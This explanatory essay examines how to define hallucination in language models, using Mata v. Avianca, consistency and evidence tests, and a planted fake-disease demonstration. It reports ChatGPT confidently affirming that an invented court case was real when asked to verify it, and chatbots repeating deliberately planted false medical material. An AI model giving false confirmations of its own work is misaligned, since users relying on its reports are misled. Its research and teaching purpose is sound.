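# Hallucination in language models defined as inconsistency with evidence and with the model's own statements

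## How language models come to state falsehoods, and what such statements are called

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces new text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product built on one. These programs often give accurate answers and sometimes give false ones, in the same fluent and assured prose. Researchers call the false or unsupported answers hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word covers, particularly about what an output must conflict with to count as a hallucination.

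The most famous example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in New York described in the federal judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents for the view that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit for filing. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated cases in response. A colleague signed the resulting brief without reading any of the decisions it cited, and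 filed it on 1 March 2023.

Six of those decisions did not exist. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", named a panel of three real judges, but its docket number and its page reference in the Federal Reporter (the published series of appeals-court decisions) belonged to other cases. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. The court then ordered Mata's side to produce them, and Schwartz compiled excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated. The text of "Varghese" contradicted itself, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The case is first a claim for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused a seat on an overbooked flight. The plaintiff is in Chapter 7 bankruptcy at one point and in Chapter 13 at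 another, with no explanation.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT about its own output: "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and that the decisions could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. It is unclear when he asked. His affidavit in May suggested that he had checked before one of the two filings, but his declaration in June put the exchange after the judge had threatened sanctions. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. On either account, the check was useless, because ChatGPT confirmed that Varghese was real even though the invented opinion conflicted with the published law reports and with itself.

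Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases like this one. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and stood at 117 with about five weeks left in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

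Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which someone only alleged the use of AI. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed. It also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI tools.

### How a model produces an answer

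A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer ends. Training sets these probabilities, first by having the model predict the next token in existing writing and later by rewarding preferred answers. These rewards can favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

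The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities. This is called sampling, and an answer produced this way is a sample. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be picked, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

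Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The court decided Varghese in", and only three years have any real probability: 2019 (50%), 2017 (30%) and 2014 (20%). Temperature changes these probabilities as follows (rounded).

| Temperature | 2019 | 2017 | 2014 | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% | 35% |

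As the temperature approaches zero, every sample becomes "2019". But there was no such decision, so all three years are wrong, however often the model repeats one of them. The model's probabilities measure which text is likely to follow. They add up to 1 whether or not the case exists, and a warning that it does not exist will appear only if that warning is likely text. How much the samples agree depends partly on settings such as temperature, which matters for any test that looks for hallucinations by asking the same question several times.

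The model works from a body of text called its context, which contains the operator's instructions, any documents the user has supplied, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers. A question like "Is Varghese a real case?" is added to this context, and the model generates its reply in the same way it generated the case. Unless someone has connected the model to an outside source, no step in the process involves checking a law report.

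In retrieval, software searches a database or the web and puts the passages it finds into the context before the model answers. This makes the answer more likely to match the passages but doesn't guarantee it. Legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tools tested are now at least a year old, so those rates are a poor guide to current tools.

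### Comparing sentences and grading detectors

An answer usually contains several assertions, some right and some wrong, so researchers break it into claims, which are single statements that a reader can check separately. "Judge Jordan wrote the Varghese decision in 2019" includes at least three claims: that the decision exists, that Jordan wrote it, and that it dates from 2019.

A text can entail a claim, contradict it, or be neutral towards it. The text entails the claim if anyone who accepts the text must, on an ordinary reading, also accept the claim. It contradicts the claim if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise it is neutral. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The article entails "An Ebola vaccine had approval by 2020" and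 contradicts "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021". It is neutral towards "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine", because the article contains nothing about those trials.

Entailment need not hold in both directions. The sentence about 2020 does not entail the article's sentence, because the approval could have come in 2018. A contradiction can also depend on a single small word. Without "first", the claim about 2021 would not contradict the article, since a regulator could have approved a second vaccine that year. A program that compares vocabulary will miss these distinctions, so automatic checkers often use a model trained to sort pairs of sentences into the three classes.

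Most detectors score each answer by how suspect it looks. The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a detector gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true answer. The exception is the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

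The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but it doesn't determine the threshold for rejecting one. It also doesn't reflect how common false answers are. A detector that flags 90% of false answers and 10% of true ones is good by most standards. But if 10 answers in 1,000 are false, it will flag 9 of them along with 99 true answers, so a user who checks every flagged answer will find that most are true.

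### The word "hallucination"

In computer vision, "hallucination" first referred to a useful technique, filling in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution picture. Ji and colleagues trace that sense to work by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade. Language researchers later used the word for a fault. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote in a blog post that a small language model had "hallucinated" a link. A few years later, machine translation researchers were regularly using the word for output completely unrelated to the source sentence. In early experiments, they induced such output deliberately by changing the input slightly and looking for translations that became much worse. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes these cases from "natural" hallucinations, which occur on unaltered input and are rare.

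Hallucinations were common in summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles and had trained annotators mark every stretch of a one-sentence summary that the article did not support. Three annotators judged each summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one such stretch. The systems in that study are long obsolete, but its distinction between two kinds of hallucination has lasted. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material in the document, while extrinsic ones add material that is not in it.

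One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith would be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which Maynez and colleagues class as an intrinsic hallucination because Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", and they class "Nigel" as extrinsic. They also class "2016" as extrinsic, although one system correctly added it as the year of the election, and the journalist's own summary also included it. A hallucination can therefore be true under their definition, though they found that over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

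Ji and colleagues define the terms differently. For them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a claim that the source can neither support nor contradict. The two versions are often treated as the same, but they classify the London examples differently. The article does not rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so that phrase becomes extrinsic. It does give Goldsmith's first name as Zac, so "Nigel" looks intrinsic. The later version is more useful for testing because it depends only on whether the claim contradicts the source or is neutral to it, and requires no theory of where the system got its words. It has also become standard, judging by the history of the term in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026).

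Both versions require a source, and a chatbot often has none. Schwartz, for example, gave ChatGPT no document. As people began asking these systems open questions, the word came to cover factual error in general. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists several definitions from 2019 and 2020 that describe hallucination as unfaithfulness to the input. In 2021, when Meta released a chatbot, it defined hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true", without mentioning an input. This wider sense is now common for large language models, as *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) notes. The word has since come to cover actions too. In this usage, a program that operates other software can hallucinate by acting in a way that does not fit its instructions or what has happened so far.

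Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the term is used in its old or new sense. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct.

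### Objections and alternatives

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In psychology it means a perception without a corresponding stimulus, and a text model does not perceive anything. Ji and colleagues defend the term, arguing that hallucinated text, like a hallucinated sight, is hard to tell from the real thing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the term personifies software and makes errors sound like quirks. Others add that the metaphor helps companies avoid responsibility for their products' output.

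"Fabrication" is narrower. It fits an invented particular, such as a case, a quotation or an event that never existed. But it doesn't cover every error in *Mata*, where Charlotin counts ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented authorities and one false quotation. The invented "Varghese" opinion cites *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, in a discussion of bankruptcy. "Fabrication" also suggests deliberate deception, and whether a model's output can involve anything like intent is a separate question. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth.

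"Confabulation" avoids the suggestion of intent. Neurologists use it for false memories that a patient reports sincerely, often after brain damage. It arguably fits language models better than "hallucination" because it describes a fault in output rather than perception. But it is still a diagnosis, and critics of psychological vocabulary for machines object to it on the same grounds as "hallucination". In work on language models, the word has also come to mean a false answer that changes from one sample to the next. The medical term does not imply this variation, since a patient's confabulations can be coherent and consistent.

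## The definition and its two readings

One definition of hallucination does without the word "false". On this definition, a language model hallucinates when it confidently asserts something inconsistent with the evidence and with its own other statements. For a single claim, that gives three conditions:

1. The output asserts the claim confidently.
2. The claim conflicts with the reference, meaning the body of evidence (a document, a database, a log) that the evaluator has chosen to judge it against.
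3. The claim conflicts with at least one other statement the model has made.

"Conflicts" here means "contradicts", so a claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts does not meet the second condition. The evidence test checks the second condition, and the self-consistency test checks the third.

The first condition is about wording. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes hallucination as inaccurate statements made "with a highly confident tone". But its formula flags any output whose probability of passing verification falls below a threshold, regardless of tone. Without the first condition, "The crossing takes 35 minutes" and "I think it takes about 35 minutes, but check" count as the same error if the time is wrong. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true" when they break an answer into claims. According to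 *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), most evaluations check only whether the answer is correct, so they cannot tell a confident mistake from a hedged one.

The third condition leaves open which other statements count. The narrowest choice is the rest of the same answer. A wider one adds the earlier conversation, and a still wider one adds other samples, which the user normally never sees. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two wordings of one question about a company's second-quarter profit produce $3.7 billion and $4.1 billion. Neither answer contradicts itself, so the conflict appears only when the two are compared.

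### Why "inconsistent" instead of "false"

Evaluators can't observe the truth directly, so they compare statements with sources. Someone who marks "George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out" as true is relying on something they have read. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test a statement s against a passage P by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". Their passage dates Harrison's birth to 25 February 1943 and the album to November 1968, so the statement passes. If the passage had put his birth in 1941, "he was 27" would have passed instead. Rashkin and colleagues accept this result, avoiding absolute judgments of factuality and leaving the quality of the source to a separate measure.

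Their test is harder to pass than the evidence test. A statement fails their test whenever the passage does not support it, but it fails the evidence test only when the evidence contradicts it.

Open questions come with no passage to check the answer against, and no single reference covers everything a user might ask. Liu and colleagues recommend using a bounded and dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and describe the result as a judgment of "referential consistency" rather than absolute truth. Two evaluators who disagree can then go back to the same text and find out why, though their judgments can be no better than that text.

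The self-consistency test needs no reference, so it is useful when nobody knows the correct answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests whether a model's answers to a set of questions satisfy a relation that the correct answers must satisfy. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure shows, before the tournament starts, that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

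They also tested a chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the engine's evaluation should not change. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. The engine ran deterministically, so it would have given the same evaluation if shown the same board twice. Repeating a question can therefore miss contradictions that a related question would expose.

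### Two taxonomies behind the definition

Both kinds of conflict were already in the research literature, in surveys that sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, have three types:

- *Input-conflicting* hallucination departs from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a text about "my friend Hill", and the summary calls him Lucas.
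- *Context-conflicting* hallucination contradicts what the model generated earlier. An answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and ends up discussing "Stern", his predecessor.
- *Fact-conflicting* hallucination contradicts established knowledge of the world. The model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

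The first and third types mostly fall under the evidence test. The reference is the user's text for the first type and general knowledge for the third. The second type falls under the self-consistency test.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into two types. Factuality hallucinations depart from verifiable facts about the world. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, from the supplied context or from the output's own logic. They call the last kind logical inconsistency and give the example of a model solving 2x + 3 = 11, which correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then divides by 2 and gets x = 3. A checker can find both self-contradictions and departures from instructions without knowing anything about the outside world, and a later taxonomy, *HAD* (2025), keeps them grouped for that reason.

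The definition is narrower than these surveys' definitions in one respect. Huang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model, asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is useless, but the definition excludes it because it doesn't contradict the evidence or anything else the model has said.

In another respect the definition is wider, because it includes answers that change from one sample to the next. Neither survey has a category for these. Both cover conflicts within an answer or a conversation.

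The definition differs most from the surveys in joining the two kinds of conflict with "and". The surveys list types of hallucination, and an output that fits any one of them is a hallucination. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* likewise uses "or", describing hallucinated content as unsupported, internally inconsistent or contradicted by evidence.

### If the claim must fail both tests

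Read literally, "and" means that a confident claim is a hallucination only if it conflicts with both the reference and the model's other statements. *Mata v. Avianca* is a counterexample to this "both" reading. ChatGPT asserted without hedging that the Varghese decision existed, and the clerk of the appeals court contradicted it, so the claim meets the first two conditions. But when Schwartz asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT stood by it, so the claim fails the third condition and the definition excludes this notorious hallucination. The "both" reading can at most classify details inside the invented opinion as hallucinations, such as the plaintiff's changing name, but not the claim that the opinion is genuine.

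ChatGPT might have said the case was not real if Schwartz had asked twenty more times. The definition would then correctly classify the original claim as a hallucination, but it would still be flawed because the classification would depend on how long someone kept asking.

The "both" reading also counts wrong answers that keep changing as hallucinations but excludes stable ones, which are worse because they give the user no warning. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes that a good model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. The inconsistency gives the user a chance to notice the error.

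Someone who needs to be nearly certain before calling an answer a hallucination might reasonably require it to fail both tests. If each test wrongly flags 10% of sound claims and their errors are independent, only 1% of sound claims will fail both, while 19% will fail at least one. This is an argument about how to use imperfect tests, though, and it gives no reason to think a falsehood is acceptable when the model repeats it consistently.

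The design of a checking system can also introduce the "both" reading. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, outputs that fail the self-consistency test go on to stricter validation, which saves effort. But if only those outputs were checked against evidence, a false claim that the model repeats consistently would never be checked.

### If failing one test is enough

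Under the "either" reading, a confident claim is a hallucination if it conflicts with the reference or with the model's other statements. This correctly makes the Varghese claim a hallucination, but it can also make true claims count as hallucinations.

Suppose a ferry company's timetable gives the crossing as 55 minutes, but a model tells a passenger that it takes 35. The passenger objects, and the model replies, "I was wrong. The crossing takes 55 minutes." The second answer matches the timetable but contradicts the first, so it counts as a hallucination under the "either" reading. By this count, the model would have done better to repeat its mistake, because it would then have one false claim against the reference and no conflict with itself.

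Contradiction is symmetric, so when a model corrects an earlier statement, the definition gives no basis for rejecting one statement rather than the other. To avoid counting the correction as a hallucination, the definition needs an extra rule, for example that a statement the model has withdrawn no longer counts among its statements.

If other samples count as the model's own statements, the "either" reading classifies correct answers as hallucinations, as well as corrections. When a model answers a question correctly 19 times and wrongly once, each correct answer conflicts with the wrong one, so all 20 count as hallucinations.

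The "either" reading has the advantage that it can identify errors even where no reference exists, as with forecasts, while the "both" reading cannot. As Fluri and colleagues point out, inconsistency within a set of statements shows that at least one of them is wrong. It doesn't show which one, so it is a poor basis for rejecting any particular statement.

### The four cells

The reference either supports a claim or contradicts it. Separately, the claim is stable if the model's other statements agree with it, and unstable if some conflict with it. Suppose the ferry timetable also lists a last boat at 21:40, a £3 charge for bicycles and free travel for dogs. Someone asks a model about each point ten times, and it answers without hedging every time.

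| Cell | Claim in one answer | The ten answers | "Both" reading | "Either" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, stable | The last boat leaves at 21:40 | All say 21:40 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Supported, unstable | A bicycle costs £3 | Six say £3, four say £5 | Acceptable | Hallucination |
| Contradicted, stable | Dogs pay half fare | All say half fare | Acceptable | Hallucination |
| Contradicted, unstable | The crossing takes 35 minutes | 35, 40, 55 and 70 minutes all appear | Hallucination | Hallucination |

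The readings agree on the first and last rows. The "both" reading gives the better verdict on the bicycle, since a passenger who reads that it costs £3 has the right price, and the "either" reading gives the better verdict on the dogs. Neither reading gets all four rows right. A definition that used only the evidence test would, but it could not be applied where there was no timetable.

The same model can give answers in both unstable cells when asked the same question. The four answers that price a bicycle at £5 belong in the bottom row, while the other six are correct, so which cell a passenger's answer falls in is a matter of luck. For this reason Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), who also cross correctness with consistency in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, merge the two cells into one category called "randomness". They argue that a correct answer that depends on the wording of the question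 deserves as much caution as an incorrect one, because another wording could have produced a falsehood. This is a sensible way to grade a model, but less sensible for judging a claim, because it treats the right price and the wrong price alike.

Researchers also use different cut-offs for calling an answer stable. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count a wrong answer as a stable error only if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the answer the model gives at temperature zero. They treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Ganesh and colleagues instead vary the question, by paraphrasing it or reordering its multiple-choice options. They call an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions of the question produce the same choice at least 80% of the time.

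These standards can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 95% of the time and a second wrong answer otherwise, whether the variation comes from sampling or from wording. Answers to two versions of the question will match about 90% of the time, which easily counts as stable by the second standard. But the chance that 15 independent samples all match the usual answer is 46%, so the error will more often than not count as unstable by the first. A reported share of stable errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off used.

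The table has no row for unsupported claims, which the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. If the model says that the ferry has a café and the timetable does not mention one, the claim passes the evidence test, and it is not a hallucination under either reading as long as the model stays consistent about it. Researchers disagree about such claims. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting to keep the standard clear, though they concede that some of it, such as an idea for a research paper, may be harmless. Liu and colleagues mark such claims "unknown" and do not treat them as hallucinations.

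This matters because inventions are often unsupported in this way. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". No such animal existed, but zoologists don't record which animals never existed. A record that doesn't mention the tiger contradicts the claim only if the record is supposed to be complete.

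## What counts as evidence

Whether a missing entry counts against a claim depends on what the evaluator assumes about the record, and evaluators often leave such assumptions unstated. Liu and colleagues propose a framework for stating them, which has four parts:

- The *reference world*, W, is the standard of correctness. It can be a document, a database, a game or a running program. Formally it is a triple (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, conversation, logs), and R is a set of rules limiting which states can go with which histories.
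- The *view function*, V, picks out the part of W that the model can see when it receives an input x.
- The *conflict policy*, P, settles which source prevails when two disagree, for example that a database overrides text in the prompt.
- The *truth function*, T, takes the input and a single claim c and returns one of three values: true, false or unknown.

Let C(y) be the set of claims that a user can find in an output y. Then y is a hallucination with respect to W and P exactly when T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y). A biography with one wrong date therefore gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. A claim marked unknown never makes an output a hallucination.

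A false claim is still an error when the model's view is too narrow to show that it is false. In one of their examples, a model with no documents to consult answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won it, but nothing in the model's view could have shown that. Similarly, if White's king has moved and then returned to its original square, "White can still castle" is false even when the model has seen only the current position. The view still matters for diagnosis because it separates errors that better retrieval might prevent from errors a model makes even though its view contains the right answer.

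Liu and colleagues' formal definition does not quite match their description of it. They call hallucination "inaccurate world modeling", and they want to exclude cases where a model has some sign of its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway. But the truth function evaluates only the claims in the output. A confident guess and an inaccurate world model can produce the same false sentence, and the function gives both the same label. The formal definition is more useful, since an evaluator can apply it without knowing what happened inside the model.

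### How the verdict changes with the reference

Liu and colleagues pose the Sherlock Holmes case without working it through, but it is easy to analyze in the framework. The model answered that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. If W is the user's passage about Baker Street and the policy P lets nothing override it, then "He has no real address" is false, because the passage gives one, and the answer is a hallucination. If W is the real world and P lets general knowledge override the passage, both parts of the answer are true. The passage is in the model's view in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because W and P differ.

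Liu and colleagues work through an example in which a model summarizes an article about company earnings. The article says that TechCorp's third-quarter revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chain disruptions for the shortfall, and the shares fell 8%. The model's summary says that TechCorp "exceeded analyst expectations" with revenue of $2.1 billion and that Smith praised its strong performance. With the article as W and no outside knowledge allowed, they mark the revenue figure true and the other two claims false.

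The article plainly contradicts the claim about expectations, but the claim about praise is less simple. Liu and colleagues mark it false because Smith was explaining a shortfall. But executives often explain a shortfall and praise the company in the same statement, so the article alone does not strictly rule out the praise. The claim is false under one of the rules in R, which treats the article as a complete description of the events, so any praise the article leaves out never happened.

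The table shows the verdicts with and without that rule. The last column shows the verdicts that would apply if TechCorp later restated its revenue as $2.4 billion and the evaluator added the new accounts to the reference, letting them override the article.

| Claim in the summary | Article, assumed complete | Article, not assumed complete | Restated accounts override the article |
|---|---|---|---|
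| Revenue was $2.1 billion | True | True | False |
| TechCorp exceeded expectations | False | False | True |
| Smith praised the strong performance | False | Unknown | Unknown |

The restatement reverses the first two verdicts, although the summary is unchanged. The verdict also depends on how the evaluator phrases the claim. Liu and colleagues phrase the first claim as "TechCorp reported Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion", which would stay true after a restatement because the company did report that figure.

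### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

A claim is contradicted when the truth function returns "false" and unsupported when it returns "unknown". The two can be hard to tell apart even when everyone agrees on the reference. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the software retrieves a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from the film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital and its location false but the population unknown, because the fictional country might have a population that the document doesn't give. These labels seem to apply different standards. If the question is about the real world, Freedonia has no inhabitants, and if it is about the film, the document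 doesn't rule out a fictional capital either.

The closed-world assumption, a term from database theory, treats anything missing from a record as false. Without it, a missing entry is not evidence either way. The assumption is reasonable for a flight's passenger list, since someone whose name is missing was almost certainly not on board, but not for a newspaper archive, because most people who catch a flight never make the news. Liu and colleagues rely on the assumption more often than is obvious. Their Nobel example includes a rule that the official records uniquely determine each year's winners. Without that rule, Fosse's win would not contradict Murakami's, because two writers can share the prize.

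Invented citations are the most important case. Suppose a model cites a paper, and a search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, finds nothing with that title. The paper could still be in a journal that PubMed omits, so strictly speaking, the claim that it exists is only unsupported. The search would contradict the claim only if PubMed listed every paper.

An evaluator who treats an incomplete index as complete can mistake real papers for fabrications. Suppose a model produces 200 citations, of which 180 are real and 20 invented, and the index covers 95% of real papers. The search will fail to find the 20 invented papers and 9 real ones. If the evaluator marks all 29 as fabrications, 9 of them (31%) will be marked wrongly.

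An evaluator can often avoid this problem because a citation makes several claims at once. Besides a title, it may give a journal, a volume, page numbers and an identifier that belongs to exactly one paper. If the identifier leads to a different paper, that paper contradicts the citation, however incomplete the index is. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern in published articles. An earlier audit of open-access papers by the same team flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, in which plausible but nonexistent titles came with identifiers for unrelated papers. In one article on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The docket number given for "Varghese" likewise belonged to a different case.

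However, an identifier that leads elsewhere doesn't prove that the cited paper is invented, because the model may have named a real paper and got the identifier wrong. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six reviews on mental health topics. Of its 176 citations, 35 were to papers that did not exist, and another 64 were to real papers but contained bibliographic errors. The fabrication rate, which measures how often the model invents research, is therefore 20%. But 56% of the citations contain at least one false claim, and Liu and colleagues' definition would count all of those as hallucinations.

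### Evidence that is mistaken, old or divided

A supplied document can be wrong. Suppose an article misdates an election and a model's summary gives the right year. An evaluator who treats the article as overriding all other evidence would count the correction as false. That is defensible for a summary, because the reader may want to quote the article, and a silent correction would mislead them about what it says. But it would be perverse to prefer a model that repeats every error it finds. The model can avoid both problems by writing "The article gives 2015, but the election was in 2016". An evaluator can then check the first claim against the article and the second against other evidence. This wording resembles the "According to P" test of Rashkin and colleagues, except that the model makes the attribution itself.

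Old evidence causes a similar problem. An evaluator who uses a January snapshot of Wikipedia will mark a correct answer false in June if the facts have changed since, and models that can search the web will be affected most. Dating the reference explains the error but doesn't fix it, so the evaluator also needs to restrict the questions to facts as they stood in January or update the reference. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the harder case in which the reference changes during a long task. For example, if someone edits a file after an agent reads it and the agent then describes the old contents as current, its claim is false, although it would have been true when the agent read the file.

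When sources disagree, the conflict policy determines how the evaluator labels an answer. If a pharmacy's website gives its closing time as 8 pm and a business directory gives 6 pm, the evaluator might trust the website, trust the more recent source, or mark both answers unknown. The last policy lets a model assert either time without hedging and without penalty. It also uses "unknown" both when no evidence exists and when the evidence conflicts.

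Liu and colleagues don't think every task has a single correct ranking of sources, but they recommend telling the model which sources to trust before testing it. Without that instruction, a model may pick the wrong source even if it has read both correctly.

### An invented disease

These problems become harder when someone has planted the evidence. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania to show her students how material on the web reaches chatbots' answers. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she created a fake researcher at a fake university because she expected such sources to carry weight, and that she did not attempt a mass campaign. Her team put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without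 peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

The papers were deliberately absurd. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in which people spent up to 12 hours a day for four weeks under a lamp described as blue, although its wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red. It reports that eyelid pigmentation rose by 15% in the exposed group and by less than 2% in the control group. The text refers to "fifty made-up individuals", and the listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery".

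Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned her screen use.

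This was a demonstration more than a measurement. Osmanovic Thunström's account gives no count of prompts or answers, so it cannot support an error rate. It also describes no control, such as a second invented disease that nobody had written about, so it is hard to tell how often a chatbot would have treated any medical-sounding name as a real disease. The answers to the symptom questions are better evidence that the planted material had an effect, because the chatbot supplied the disease's name itself.

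It is less clear how the material reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, but the April answers came only a few weeks after the first blog post appeared in March 2024, which is very little time for new text to get into a trained model. Web search is a likelier route. The April answers cannot have come from the trial preprint, which went online on 6 May.

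*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a much larger test, which Omar and colleagues published in 2026. They ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. Safety filters could not reliably tell fabricated claims from true ones when the claims were in familiar clinical language. This result is better evidence of a general weakness than a few answers about one disease.

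Whether Gemini hallucinated depends on the reference. If W consists of the blog posts, its statement about blue light is supported, and the error is in the source. If W is the medical literature, which has no such disease, the statement is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown without it. If W includes what Osmanovic Thunström knew, the statement is false. The preprints make the first verdict less certain, because a document that describes its own participants as made up is poor evidence for its trial results. A model that presented those results as real would have misrepresented its source as well as relied on a bad one.

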